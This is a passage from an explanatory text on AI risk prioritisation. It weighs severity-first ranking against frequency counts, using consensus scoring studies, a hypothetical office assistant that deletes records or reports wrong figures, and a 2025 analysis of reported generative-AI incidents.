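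Both systems can also miss some failures. Deleting a company's customer records is far too small a harm for a framework about thousands of deaths, but too rare to rank high in a count of bugs. The office assistant's developers would need to set their own limit for it.

### The costs of putting severity first

Severity scores are subjective, and discussion can bring them closer together without making them more accurate. In the "One Bed" study, 12 team members scored each risk, saw the group's average and adjusted their scores until they agreed. If most of them had underestimated a danger, the one person who had scored it correctly might well have moved towards the others. The physicists in Ontario kept their individual scores, which preserved real differences between hospitals but left them with three possible lists.

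Teams can also spend a lot of time on failures that may never happen. The Ontario group met about once a month for roughly three years, and Rangel and colleagues warn that its list may still underrepresent unrecognised failures. Suppose the office assistant's developers delay a finished fix for all wrong figures by 20 weeks while they prepare for disasters they have only imagined. The delay costs about 69,000, as much as seven average deletions. The preparation is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that, and the developers have no past cases from which to estimate how much it will prevent.

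*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) accepts that some work on existential risks is essential, but argues that reducing risk today requires understanding the harms already happening. It analyses 499 publicly reported incidents and finds that malicious use was a prevalent cause. The study acknowledges that these reports probably don't represent the range or frequency of real harms, so a developer can't use them to decide how to divide its effort.

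A team with good estimates can also be wrong to always put the most severe category first. For example, once the office assistant's developers had cut deletions to one a month, wrong figures would do more harm overall.
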